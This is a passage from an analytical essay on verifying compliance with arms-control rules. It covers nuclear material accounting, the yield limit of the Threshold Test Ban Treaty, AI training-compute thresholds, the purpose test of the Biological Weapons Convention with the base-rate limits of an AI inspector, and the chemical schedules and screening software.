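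Measurement error also limits what a numeric threshold can detect. Cochran reports that the accounts of a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, are typically off by 0.5 to 1% of the material passing through. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, processes 800 kg of plutonium, so its annual discrepancy is 4 to 8 kg, up to one significant quantity. A commercial plant can be ten times larger, and its operators could divert 8 kg in about a month without exceeding the normal error. Lowering the threshold to 1 kg would produce more alarms without improving the measurements, and inspectors could resolve those alarms only by shutting the plant and cleaning it out, as Cochran and Paine think they should.

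A state that diverts 3 kg of plutonium to a weapon has broken its agreement, because the IAEA's definition of diversion contains no minimum amount. A program that reported a violation whenever 8 kg or more went missing would miss this diversion. At a large reprocessing plant, it would also report measurement errors as violations.

### 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited American and Soviet underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Timerbaev (2007), who represented the Soviet foreign ministry in the talks, describes them in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*. The delegations printed the finished text on treaty paper with a blank space for the number. Soviet weapons agencies had wanted a graded quota, with one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. The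 Americans would not discuss figures, and the Soviet delegation saw that a quota would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, so ease of checking shaped the rule before anyone chose the number.

Ten years later a former deputy to Henry Kissinger told Timerbaev how the leaders had chosen the limit. The American military wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought that too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. At the Moscow summit President Nixon proposed 150 instead, and Leonid Brezhnev accepted it over Gromyko's objections. Timerbaev was not present but considers the account fairly reliable. It includes no technical reason for choosing 150 kilotons over 200.

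The limit ended very large tests, but yield was a poor proxy for restraint in weapons development. From 1969 to 1973 the Soviet Union had carried out 18 tests above 150 kilotons and the United States seven. By then, both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, concluded that the treaty had not prevented the development of new types of warhead.

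The public quarrel was about measurement. Foreign analysts had to infer a test's yield from the strength of its seismic waves, using a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *Y* + bias correction

where *M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. Analysts obtained the constants *A* and *B* from American and French explosions of known size, and calibrated the formula for the Nevada test site. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, stands on old, cold rock that transmits it strongly, so the same explosion produces a larger signal there. Without the bias correction, an analyst would greatly overestimate Soviet yields. Scientific panels repeatedly advised the US government to make the correction larger, and it did so several times within about a decade. Each increase lowered the yield that analysts would infer from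 the same seismogram.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as a fact. In March 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests constituted "a likely violation of legal obligations". That August, *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed incorrect claims of cheating to a failure to account for the difference in geology. The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar view. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, but so did about as many American tests when analyzed the same way. Statistical studies found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with compliance.

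Lawful tests can easily produce such readings. American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that the true yield lies between half and double the estimate 95% of the time. Suppose the error is log-normal, so that the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the true yield. Since 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, the standard deviation is

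σ = ln 2 / 1.96 ≈ 0.354

For a test with true yield *Y*, the probability of a reading above 150 kilotons is

*P* = 1 − Φ(ln(150/*Y*) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For a 100-kiloton test, ln 1.5 is about 0.405, or 1.15 standard deviations, and 12.6% of the curve lies beyond that point. A test well within the limit would therefore appear to break it about one time in eight. For a test at exactly 150 kilotons the logarithm is zero, so half of all readings come out too high. The table repeats the calculation for better instruments and adds the chance that a real violation escapes notice.

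| Accuracy (95% of the time) | 100-kiloton test reads above 150 | 150-kiloton test reads above 150 | 200-kiloton test reads below 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 12.6% | 50% | 20.8% |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 2.5% | 50% | 8.2% |
| Within a factor of 1.3 | 0.1% | 50% | 1.6% |

Better instruments almost eliminate the risk of a false accusation over a 100-kiloton test, but they don't reduce it for a party that tests right at the 150-kiloton limit. The risk also grows with the number of tests. If measurements have factor-of-two accuracy, a country that carries out twenty 100-kiloton tests has a 93% chance that at least one measurement will exceed 150 kilotons.

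Repeated cheating is also harder to hide, as long as the measurement errors are random. A 300-kiloton test has one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the Office of Technology Assessment put the odds of three such readings in a row at roughly one in 64,000. But if the bias correction is wrong, it shifts every reading in the same direction, and more tests will not expose the mistake. The report therefore recommended calibrating the test sites with explosions of known yield. The treaty's protocol already provided for an exchange of calibration data, but only once the treaty was ratified. The Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that anyone could measure the yields well enough.

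The inspector must also decide how far above 150 kilotons a reading must be to count as evidence of a breach. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which police do not enforce at 58.7. It suggested that a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. But if readings are accurate to within a factor of two, a lawful test at the limit would read above 185 kilotons more than a quarter of the time. Raising the alarm level to 300 kilotons would cut that to one time in 40, but half of all 300-kiloton tests would then fail to trigger the alarm.

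Weapon designers also cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as a violation, although either side could ask for consultations. Records published by the US State Department include an instruction to the American ambassador in Moscow to confirm this understanding with the Soviets. A program that reported every test above 150 kilotons as a violation would therefore encode the rule incorrectly, even with perfect measurements. Applying the understanding requires deciding how small an excess is "slight" and whether the designers intended it, so the numeric limit still depends on a qualitative standard.

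American officials also changed their view of adequate precision. In 1974 they accepted an uncertainty factor of two at 90% confidence, equivalent to about 2.5 at 95%, but by 1988 they wanted 1.3. They claimed that accuracy for a new American method, which measures how fast the explosion's shock wave spreads as it crushes a cable in a nearby hole. Many people suspected that officials had chosen the standard to suit the equipment. According to the report, seismic methods could do about as well once the Soviet site was calibrated.

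The two sides settled the argument by improving the measurements, and the threshold stayed the same. Each side measured explosions at the other's test site. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols in June 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the treaty was ratified on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the ratification to the success of the joint experiments.

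### Training computation as a proxy for capability

Rules for AI usually use the amount of computation that went into training a model, counted in arithmetic operations, as a stand-in for its capability. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" as having "systemic risk", which gives its developer additional duties. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

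The presumption is rebuttable under Article 52, which lets the developer argue that a model above the line exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden lies with the developer, according to a trade briefing from Tech Jack Solutions. The European Commission can also place a model below the line in the same class if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

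The European Commission's *Article 51*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. It also directs the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, so changes to a precise number depend on a vague standard. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, and they can hardly all match the most advanced model. The threshold is therefore becoming more over-inclusive, because the definition ties a fixed number to an advancing state of the art.

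Compute is easier to measure than the yield of a foreign bomb, but somebody still has to decide what to count. Analysts commonly estimate it as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 grew out of a base model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24. The base model contains 671 billion parameters in all, but most are idle at any moment. An inspector who entered that figure would get 6 × 10^25 and put the model on the wrong side of the EU line.

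DeepSeek-R1 also shows that training compute is only loosely related to capability when models come from different years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-R1 appeared less than two years later and did far better at mathematics and programming with about a fifth of that compute. It falls below the EU threshold, while the weaker GPT-4 is above it. Compute is a better guide when comparing models that similar teams build at about the same time, because more compute then generally brings more capability.

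The gap widens because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a run at a fixed limit gains the equivalent of ten times more compute in

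8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 27 months

The range implies anywhere from 17 to 47 months. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, which is only part of what makes them useful or dangerous. The pace may also have changed since 2023.

This erosion matters more when the threshold sets a prohibition. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU figure. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they consider setting it too high much worse than setting it too low. The ban would prohibit a repeat of DeepSeek-R1,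 which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 operations. If the eight-month estimate still holds, however, a run at the limit in early 2028 would achieve what 10^25 operations achieved when they published the draft.

To address this problem, the draft allows the parties to change the thresholds and also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence. The research restriction brings back the qualitative judgement that the numeric thresholds were supposed to avoid. A count of operations cannot show whether a research project "advances towards" superintelligence, so inspectors would have to judge that from interviews and whistleblowers' reports.

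As another proxy, the draft bans clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% efficiency, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations, so the cluster limit protects that prohibition well. But they would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 in less than three weeks, so compliance with it would depend largely on developers reporting their own runs.

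The best defence of such crude numbers is that people can check them. Daley calls computing resources the most straightforward thing to monitor in AI, because data centres and their power supplies are visible and can keep logs. Scher and colleagues add that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Capability can't be counted like chips. Developers and governments can dispute which tests matter, a model may perform below its ability, and nobody can test a model until it exists. A developer can, however, calculate the compute for a training run before it begins and stop the run at a chosen total. The parties to a compute treaty would therefore have less need to forgive unintended breaches than the nuclear negotiators did.

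This defence is convincing as long as dangerous models require large clusters. More efficient methods weaken it because compute becomes a worse guide to capability, and the runs that matter become smaller and easier to hide. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using compute as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, not to determine what safety measures a developer must take.

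### What follows when a reading crosses the line

How much a threshold's faults matter depends on its legal role. The 150-kiloton limit and the draft treaty's ban at 10^24 define a breach. A party that stays just below such a limit has complied, however dangerous its activity, and an inspector who misreads the instrument can wrongly accuse a party. The parties need precise measurements and an agreed margin for error. They must also accept the number even when it serves its purpose badly, because evidence about a test's military value or a model's capability doesn't affect whether a party has complied.

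A model that crosses the EU's 10^25 threshold is presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models. Crossing it is not a violation, and the developer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the model itself. Rebuttal makes a cruder threshold tolerable, but somebody has to weigh the evidence. An AI inspector that applied this rule would have to judge the model's capabilities, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary. Rebuttal also corrects only false positives, since a developer whose powerful model falls below the threshold has no reason to mention it. The Commission's power to designate models is meant to catch those cases.

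A threshold can also serve only to trigger an inquiry. The IAEA uses significant quantities to plan how often and how thoroughly to inspect, and it has come to rely more on judgement about each state and less on fixed criteria. In Daley's reference case, the compute threshold likewise triggers declaration and monitoring rather than capping compute. A false alarm then leads only to some extra time and access for checks. If the 150-kiloton limit had only triggered requests for data, the one in eight 100-kiloton tests that read above it would have led to some unnecessary paperwork instead of a charge of cheating. Parties can therefore set this kind of threshold low and accept many false alarms.

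In Daley's case, the same figure both triggers monitoring and defines the duty to declare, because a large run is lawful but failing to declare it is a breach. The distinction between these two roles is especially important for an AI inspector that reports only breaches. When a reading crosses an inquiry threshold, the inspector has nothing to report yet and must investigate further behind its barrier. If its designers let it report the crossing itself as a violation, it would accuse a plant with an 8 kg gap in its books on the basis of a figure proposed as a provisional guide for planning inspections.

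## Violations that depend on intent or purpose

Whether a laboratory violates the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 depends on the purpose of its work. The treaty contains no numeric thresholds and no list of forbidden germs. In Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The treaty has 190 parties, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a summary by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

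Lawyers call this kind of definition a general purpose criterion, because it bans items of any kind according to their purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses one too. A 1969 British draft of the BWC defined the banned agents by their lack of a peaceful justification. The main reason for this approach is that medicine and warfare use the same organisms. A company that makes anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax bacteria, so a flat ban on the bacteria would have stopped vaccine production.

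A list would also have gone out of date, as the schedule of chemicals did. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025) describes the criterion as intentionally broad and says this breadth has helped the treaty endure scientific progress. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, add that a pathogen designed by AI is still a biological agent, so the treaty covers it without an amendment.

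The disadvantage is that two identical laboratories can have different legal status. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that US agencies had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts, and had copied and tested a Soviet germ bomblet. The agencies used harmless substitutes for the germs, and officials called the projects defensive because they showed what an enemy could do. A government that built the same factory to arm itself would have broken the treaty. American officials disagreed about whether the bomblet was legal, because the treaty's clause on weapons, unlike its clause on agents, does not mention protective purposes.

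### How to read "no justification"

The clause on agents looks simple enough to write as a logical test. For a quantity *q* of an agent of type *t*, report a violation if

there is no peaceful purpose *p* that justifies holding *q* of *t*

The test has to consider type and quantity together. A gram of anthrax bacteria may be justified where a tonne is not, and a program that approved agents by type alone would approve both. To prove a violation, an inspector has to rule out every possible explanation, because one good explanation clears the party.

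A harder problem is that "have no justification" could mean either that no peaceful purpose would justify the stock or that the party's actual purpose doesn't justify it. Suppose a vaccine plant secretly sets aside part of its normal output for weapons. Under the formula above, the plant commits no violation, because that quantity could serve a peaceful purpose. The treaty's object and purpose favour the second reading, since otherwise any state could keep a small arsenal by choosing quantities that are plausible for peaceful use. But the second reading requires the inspector to find out the party's actual purpose.

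The word "agents" is also unclear. Bijl and colleagues recount that Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of dropping an insect crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. Denmark and the Netherlands held that the BWC does not cover insects.

### Three things called intent

Bijl and colleagues call the BWC's definition "intent-based", but people use "intent" to mean a person's state of mind, the purpose of a state's programme, or the fit between an activity and its stated purpose, and any one of these can be present without the others.

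In 1975 a US Senate committee heard that a CIA scientist had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after President Nixon ordered such stocks destroyed. The scientist's intent was not obviously hostile, since the toxin had been expensive and difficult to make. The national programme's purpose was peaceful, because the government had renounced toxin weapons. But the quantity was a poor fit for that purpose, because the CIA had no peaceful project that needed enough toxin to kill thousands of people. The same 11 grams became justified later, when health officials distributed the toxin to scientists who studied nerves.

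The general law of state responsibility does not require intent unless the particular obligation does. In its 2001 commentary on that law, the International Law Commission explained that without such a requirement "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". A state that exceeds a missile limit by mistake has still breached it. The Genocide Convention, by contrast, makes intent part of the offence. In Bosnia's case against Serbia under that treaty, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if it could point to nothing else.

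Article I lies between these cases. It does not mention state of mind, so an inspector doesn't need to know what a scientist was thinking. Fit is the easiest of the three to check, because an inspector can compare a stock with the work that supposedly needs it. But a state can invent a purpose to match its stock, so a good fit doesn't establish the programme's purpose. A bad fit is stronger evidence, though it may also result from waste, poor records or scientists keeping material they no longer need.

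### Indicators and the burden of justification

An inspector who can't observe purpose has to rely on observable indicators. The table lists four common ones and gives an innocent explanation for each.

| Indicator | Why it suggests weapons | Peaceful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The site holds more of an agent than its stated research could use | Vaccine production needs large batches |
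| Secrecy | Staff publish nothing and keep visitors out | The site protects trade secrets, or hides gaps in the country's defences |
| Equipment | The site can turn liquids into fine powder | Drug companies use the same machines for inhaled medicines |
| Funding | The army pays for the work | Armies vaccinate their soldiers |

Article I requires a party to have a justification, but the treaty has no routine inspections at which the party must present it. Once an inspector treats a large stock or a closed building as an indicator of a violation, the party has to explain it or remain under suspicion.

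UN inspectors in Iraq correctly inferred a weapons purpose from material that Iraq could not account for. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons and account for related materials. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, supposedly for medical diagnosis. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was almost two centuries' supply. About 17 tonnes were unaccounted for, and the inspectors reported in April 1995 that Iraq had probably used the missing material for weapons. That July, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents in bulk, but it did not admit to filling weapons with them until August.

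The same reasoning failed in 2003. Iraq still could not document everything it had destroyed, and the US government treated the gaps as evidence of hidden weapons when it went to war. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. A party that has lost its records may be unable to prove its innocence, even to a careful inspector.

Bijl and colleagues propose a formal version of the indicator approach. An assessor grades a facility from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 4 (worst) on each of four indicators: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Technical risk includes unjustified possession of dangerous agents, and transparency includes willingness to accept audits. The assessor can then average the four scores. Bijl and colleagues assume that missing safeguards can imply intent, which they consider practically impossible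 to prove directly.

This would detect badly run laboratories better than weapons programmes. A facility with the worst score for technical risk and the best for everything else would average (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.75, which is better than Tier 2, the grade for research that is probably peaceful. A competent weapons programme could get that score by keeping good records and forming a safety committee. A poor country's public health laboratory might score much worse, even though carelessness does not violate Article I.

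Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that combining safety with security can blur the line between accidents and deliberate violations. They treat a bad grade as grounds for investigation, not as an accusation. The scheme is more defensible for that purpose, although averaging would still hide the most worrying score. An AI inspector that reports only breaches could not use the grades this way. It would need a cut-off, which would turn the grades into another yes-or-no test.

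### Why most flagged sites would be innocent

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an AI inspector checks 100,000 biological sites, and 1 in 1,000 is a violator. It detects 95% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Of the 100 violators, it flags 95. Of the 99,900 lawful sites, it flags 1,998. The probability that a flagged site is a violator is therefore

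95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

If 1 site in 1,000 were a violator, the inspector's 2% false positive rate would mean accusing about 21 lawful sites for every violator caught. The inspector would have to cut that rate to about 0.095% before half its accusations were correct. These results depend heavily on how common violations are, which nobody knows. At the 2% rate, 32% of accusations would be correct if 1 site in 100 were a violator, and 0.5% would be correct if 1 in 10,000 were.

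A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If the inspector applied such a test, with the same error rates, to the flagged sites, 90 violators and 40 lawful sites would fail both tests, and 69% of the remaining accusations would be correct. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent here. A military laboratory that develops vaccines is secretive, well funded and stocked with dangerous germs, so it would look suspicious on both tests. If the second test repeated every mistake of the first, the share of correct accusations would stay at 4.5% or fall.

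The error rates are also hard to measure. Developers could estimate false positives by testing the inspector on laboratories they trust, but they could measure detection on only a handful of confirmed weapons programmes. Those programmes are decades old, and a new violator could study how they were caught.

A clean result seems more informative. Only 5 of the 97,907 sites the inspector clears would be violators, or about 1 in 20,000, mostly because violators were rare to begin with.

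### The American proposal and its fate

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and resisted the subject of verification afterwards. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the blog The Trench by a longtime observer of the treaty's meetings, the announcement took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and no document explained it.

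Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the idea "brilliant in itself" and suggested writing it into international agreements, as Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* reported. This was a change of tone for Russia, which had accused the United States, without proof, of developing biological weapons in Ukraine.

Specialists were more cautious. Fluegel (2025), a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, reported in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that she found both scepticism and enthusiasm about AI among them, but nobody who thought it could fill the verification gap alone. Fluegel urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical content. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) concluded in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* that AI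 can assist analysts but cannot replace human judgement in serious compliance decisions.

According to SIPRI, the United States invited other countries to join the initiative at the General Assembly's disarmament committee. When the BWC's working group met in Geneva that December, the United States held a lunchtime event on 15 December but did not submit a working paper. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a topic. Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, he discussed verification at the end but did not connect it to AI.

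Diplomacy around the proposal also stalled. The working group did not finish its report, and Russia blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting, which ended after one day.

In August 2026 the working group returned to a plan for further talks on compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record of the negotiations, reported that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". Delegates also disagreed about what the talks should cover, and the Dutch facilitator resolved most of that disagreement with a text that used the language of Article I. Everyone could accept that language because they had already done so in 1972, but it doesn't settle how to recognise a violation. By the end of the session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the report, including passages settled only in informal talks.

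In October, Trump commented on renewed suspicions that Russia was developing biological weapons after a laboratory worker in Siberia died of suspected plague, according to CNN Indonesia's *Respons Trump soal Rusia Buat Senjata Biologis usai Staf Lab Tewas* (2026). Such a death is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because laboratories that work on preventing plague also handle the bacterium. Later that month, a Russian diplomat told the UN that Moscow was still waiting for the US to answer questions about military biology in Ukraine, the state outlet RT reported in *МИД* (2026).

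The working group's final scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week so that a review conference could adopt it in 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that a path towards stronger compliance and verification was still under discussion. The August text concerned a mandate for more talks, so even if the session succeeded, the parties would still be far from adopting an AI inspector.

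### What open data can show

The best case for using AI is to check the declarations that BWC parties exchange each year about their laboratories, vaccine plants and defence research. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes that AI compare these with budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. It could flag a sudden change in what a laboratory buys, or an active research group that abruptly stops publishing. A human analyst would review each flag, and the state concerned would receive the reasons and a chance to reply. The article recommends a voluntary one-year pilot that would produce leads for further inquiry rather than findings of violation.

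Comparing declarations is a sensible use of AI because they arrive in several languages and formats, and few governments have the staff to compare them all. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, notes that open-source methods now offer options that negotiators did not have around 2000. Checking declarations against outside evidence also tests whether a state's activities fit its declared purpose, which is the aspect of intent that such evidence can best address. For example, an analyst could ask why a state that declared a small diagnostic laboratory bought enough growth medium for a factory.

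However, the public data are incomplete. In the year the Georgetown article examines, 113 parties submitted declarations and 74 of them restricted access, which left public declarations from only 39 parties, about a fifth of the total. A system that used only public data would examine the most open states most closely. The parties could reduce this bias by running their own system and letting it read the restricted declarations.

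A missing declaration is also poor evidence of guilt, and a program that treated it as secrecy would mostly flag countries with understaffed ministries. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, report that 53 of 189 parties had submitted no declaration since 2020, and that 35 had never submitted one by mid-2025. They attribute the gaps mainly to a lack of staff and administrative continuity, not to political resistance.

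The case against AI verification is that more data would not reveal purpose. Smith and colleagues point out that peaceful and prohibited research often look the same. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. The odds that a site is a violator, after the inspector sees some evidence, are

odds before × (chance of the evidence at a violator / chance of the evidence at a lawful site)

In the earlier calculation, a flag multiplied the odds by 95/2, or 47.5. If a violator copies a lawful laboratory well enough, the evidence is equally likely at both, so the multiplier is 1 and the inspector learns nothing, even with a faster model and more papers to analyze.

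Evidence can sometimes establish purpose. A warhead filled with anthrax would settle most doubts, and a written order to produce one might too. Iraq's growth medium made the official explanation impossible to believe, although it did not prove a weapons programme by itself. An AI inspector with access to internal messages, accounts and production records would be more likely to find such evidence than a system that reads published papers. But states have resisted giving inspectors that kind of access, and a government that expected an AI inspector could avoid recording its orders.

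A government may maintain a large vaccine plant without having decided whether it would ever make weapons there, so even full access would reveal no hidden purpose in its files. The parties would then have to agree on how much spare capacity a peaceful programme can justify, which Article I leaves to judgement.

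## Dual-use activity and control lists

When governments cannot judge what an activity is for, they usually list chemicals, machines or genetic sequences that are useful for weapons. Anyone can check an item against the list without knowing the owner's plans. A company can do so before it buys or sells, which is hard when the rule depends on someone else's purpose. But the list also covers much ordinary business and omits whatever its drafters did not think of or could not agree on. As with numeric thresholds, how much those errors matter depends on what happens after a match.

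### A list beneath a ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both methods. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under Article II, which the OPCW publishes with the rest of the treaty, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it meets two conditions:

1. the holder intends it for a purpose that the treaty permits, and
2. its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

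The purposes permitted by the Chemical Weapons Convention include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement. Because the convention refers to intention, a stock meant for weapons violates it even if a peaceful purpose could explain the quantity. The Biological Weapons Convention leaves this question open. The same substance can also be allowed for one use and banned for another. For example, police may fire tear gas at rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

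This ban comes with three lists, called schedules, which governments use to know what to declare and inspectors use to know where to look. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 covers riskier chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in such quantities.

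All three schedules include chemicals with legitimate uses. The OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* mentions a Schedule 1 toxin that laboratories use to calibrate tests for shellfish poisoning, a Schedule 2 ingredient of water-based inks, and a Schedule 3 ingredient of shampoo. A state may therefore keep Schedule 1 chemicals, but no more than one tonne in total. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains that a state may send them only to other member states and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Purpose therefore matters even for the most tightly controlled chemicals.

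For the other two schedules, a site's duties depend on how much it handles in a year. The table combines figures from the UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), with the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Chemical | Site must declare above | OPCW may inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, specially marked toxic chemical | 1 kg | 10 kg |
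| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors (ingredients) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A site that makes more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals a year must also declare them, and thousands of sites have done so.

A state breaks the treaty by failing to declare a plant that exceeds these amounts, not by having one. The ban itself has no minimum quantity, which matters because assassins need very little, as *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2020) points out. The paper recommends ending export-control exemptions for chemicals that companies make in small quantities.

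### Entries that cover millions of molecules

A schedule entry can name one chemical or a family of chemicals. A family entry specifies a fixed molecular core and the groups of atoms allowed at each variable position. Every combination counts as listed unless the schedule exempts it.

Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023), in *Expanding the Australia Group's chemical weapons precursors control list*, describe a Schedule 2 entry with two interchangeable positions and four permitted groups. Since the order of the two groups makes no difference, the entry covers

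4 × 5 / 2 = 10 molecules

These come in variants, such as salts, so chemists already know of 84 chemicals in the family. The first entry in Schedule 1 covers more than two million molecules. One position can take any of four groups, and the other can take any chain or ring of up to ten carbon atoms, as the OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) shows. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds* puts the second entry at over five million molecules and finds no upper limit for the third, which includes certain salts without limiting the length of one of their carbon chains.

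Most of these molecules have never been made. States declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals between 1997 and the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. But a family entry covers a new member as soon as somebody makes it, which gives drafters some of the breadth Canfil recommends while keeping a definite boundary.

A customs officer who is not a chemist can't tell whether a drum contains a chemical from a family on the Convention's schedules. The Australia Group, in which 42 countries and the EU coordinate export controls, therefore lists 89 precursors individually, each with a name and registry number. Such a list can miss members of a scheduled family. Costanzi and colleagues give the example of Syria, which in 2013 declared 25 tons of a precursor that belonged to one of these families but was not on the Australia Group's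 list.

### Software that reads the schedules

To help border officers check chemicals against controlled families, Costanzi and colleagues built a prototype that uses cheminformatics, the use of computers to organise and compare chemical information. It compares molecular structures instead of words. The officer types in a name or registry number, and the program converts it into a structure and standardises it so that variants of one chemical look the same. The program then searches for matching listed chemicals and families, which takes seconds. A Canadian defence research centre tried the prototype in 2022, according to the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing*. American University has since released a free web tool, developed by Costanzi, that works on the same principle and checks three major control lists.

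Naming caused much of the trouble. A chemical can have many correct names, so not finding one on a list is weak evidence that the chemical isn't listed. A registry number avoids the problem of synonyms, but salts, mirror-image forms and versions with unusual isotopes (heavier or lighter atoms of the same element) have separate numbers. The prototype also could not convert every name and number into a structure. For one isotopic variant it failed with both, but succeeded with a structural identifier, a line of text that specifies the molecule's atoms and bonds. Customs officers seldom have these identifiers, so Costanzi and colleagues want suppliers to print them on safety data sheets. Costanzi, Slavick and colleagues (2020), in *Lists of Chemical Warfare Agents and Precursors from International Nonproliferation Frameworks*, also found a discrepancy in one of the lists while preparing them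 for a computer.

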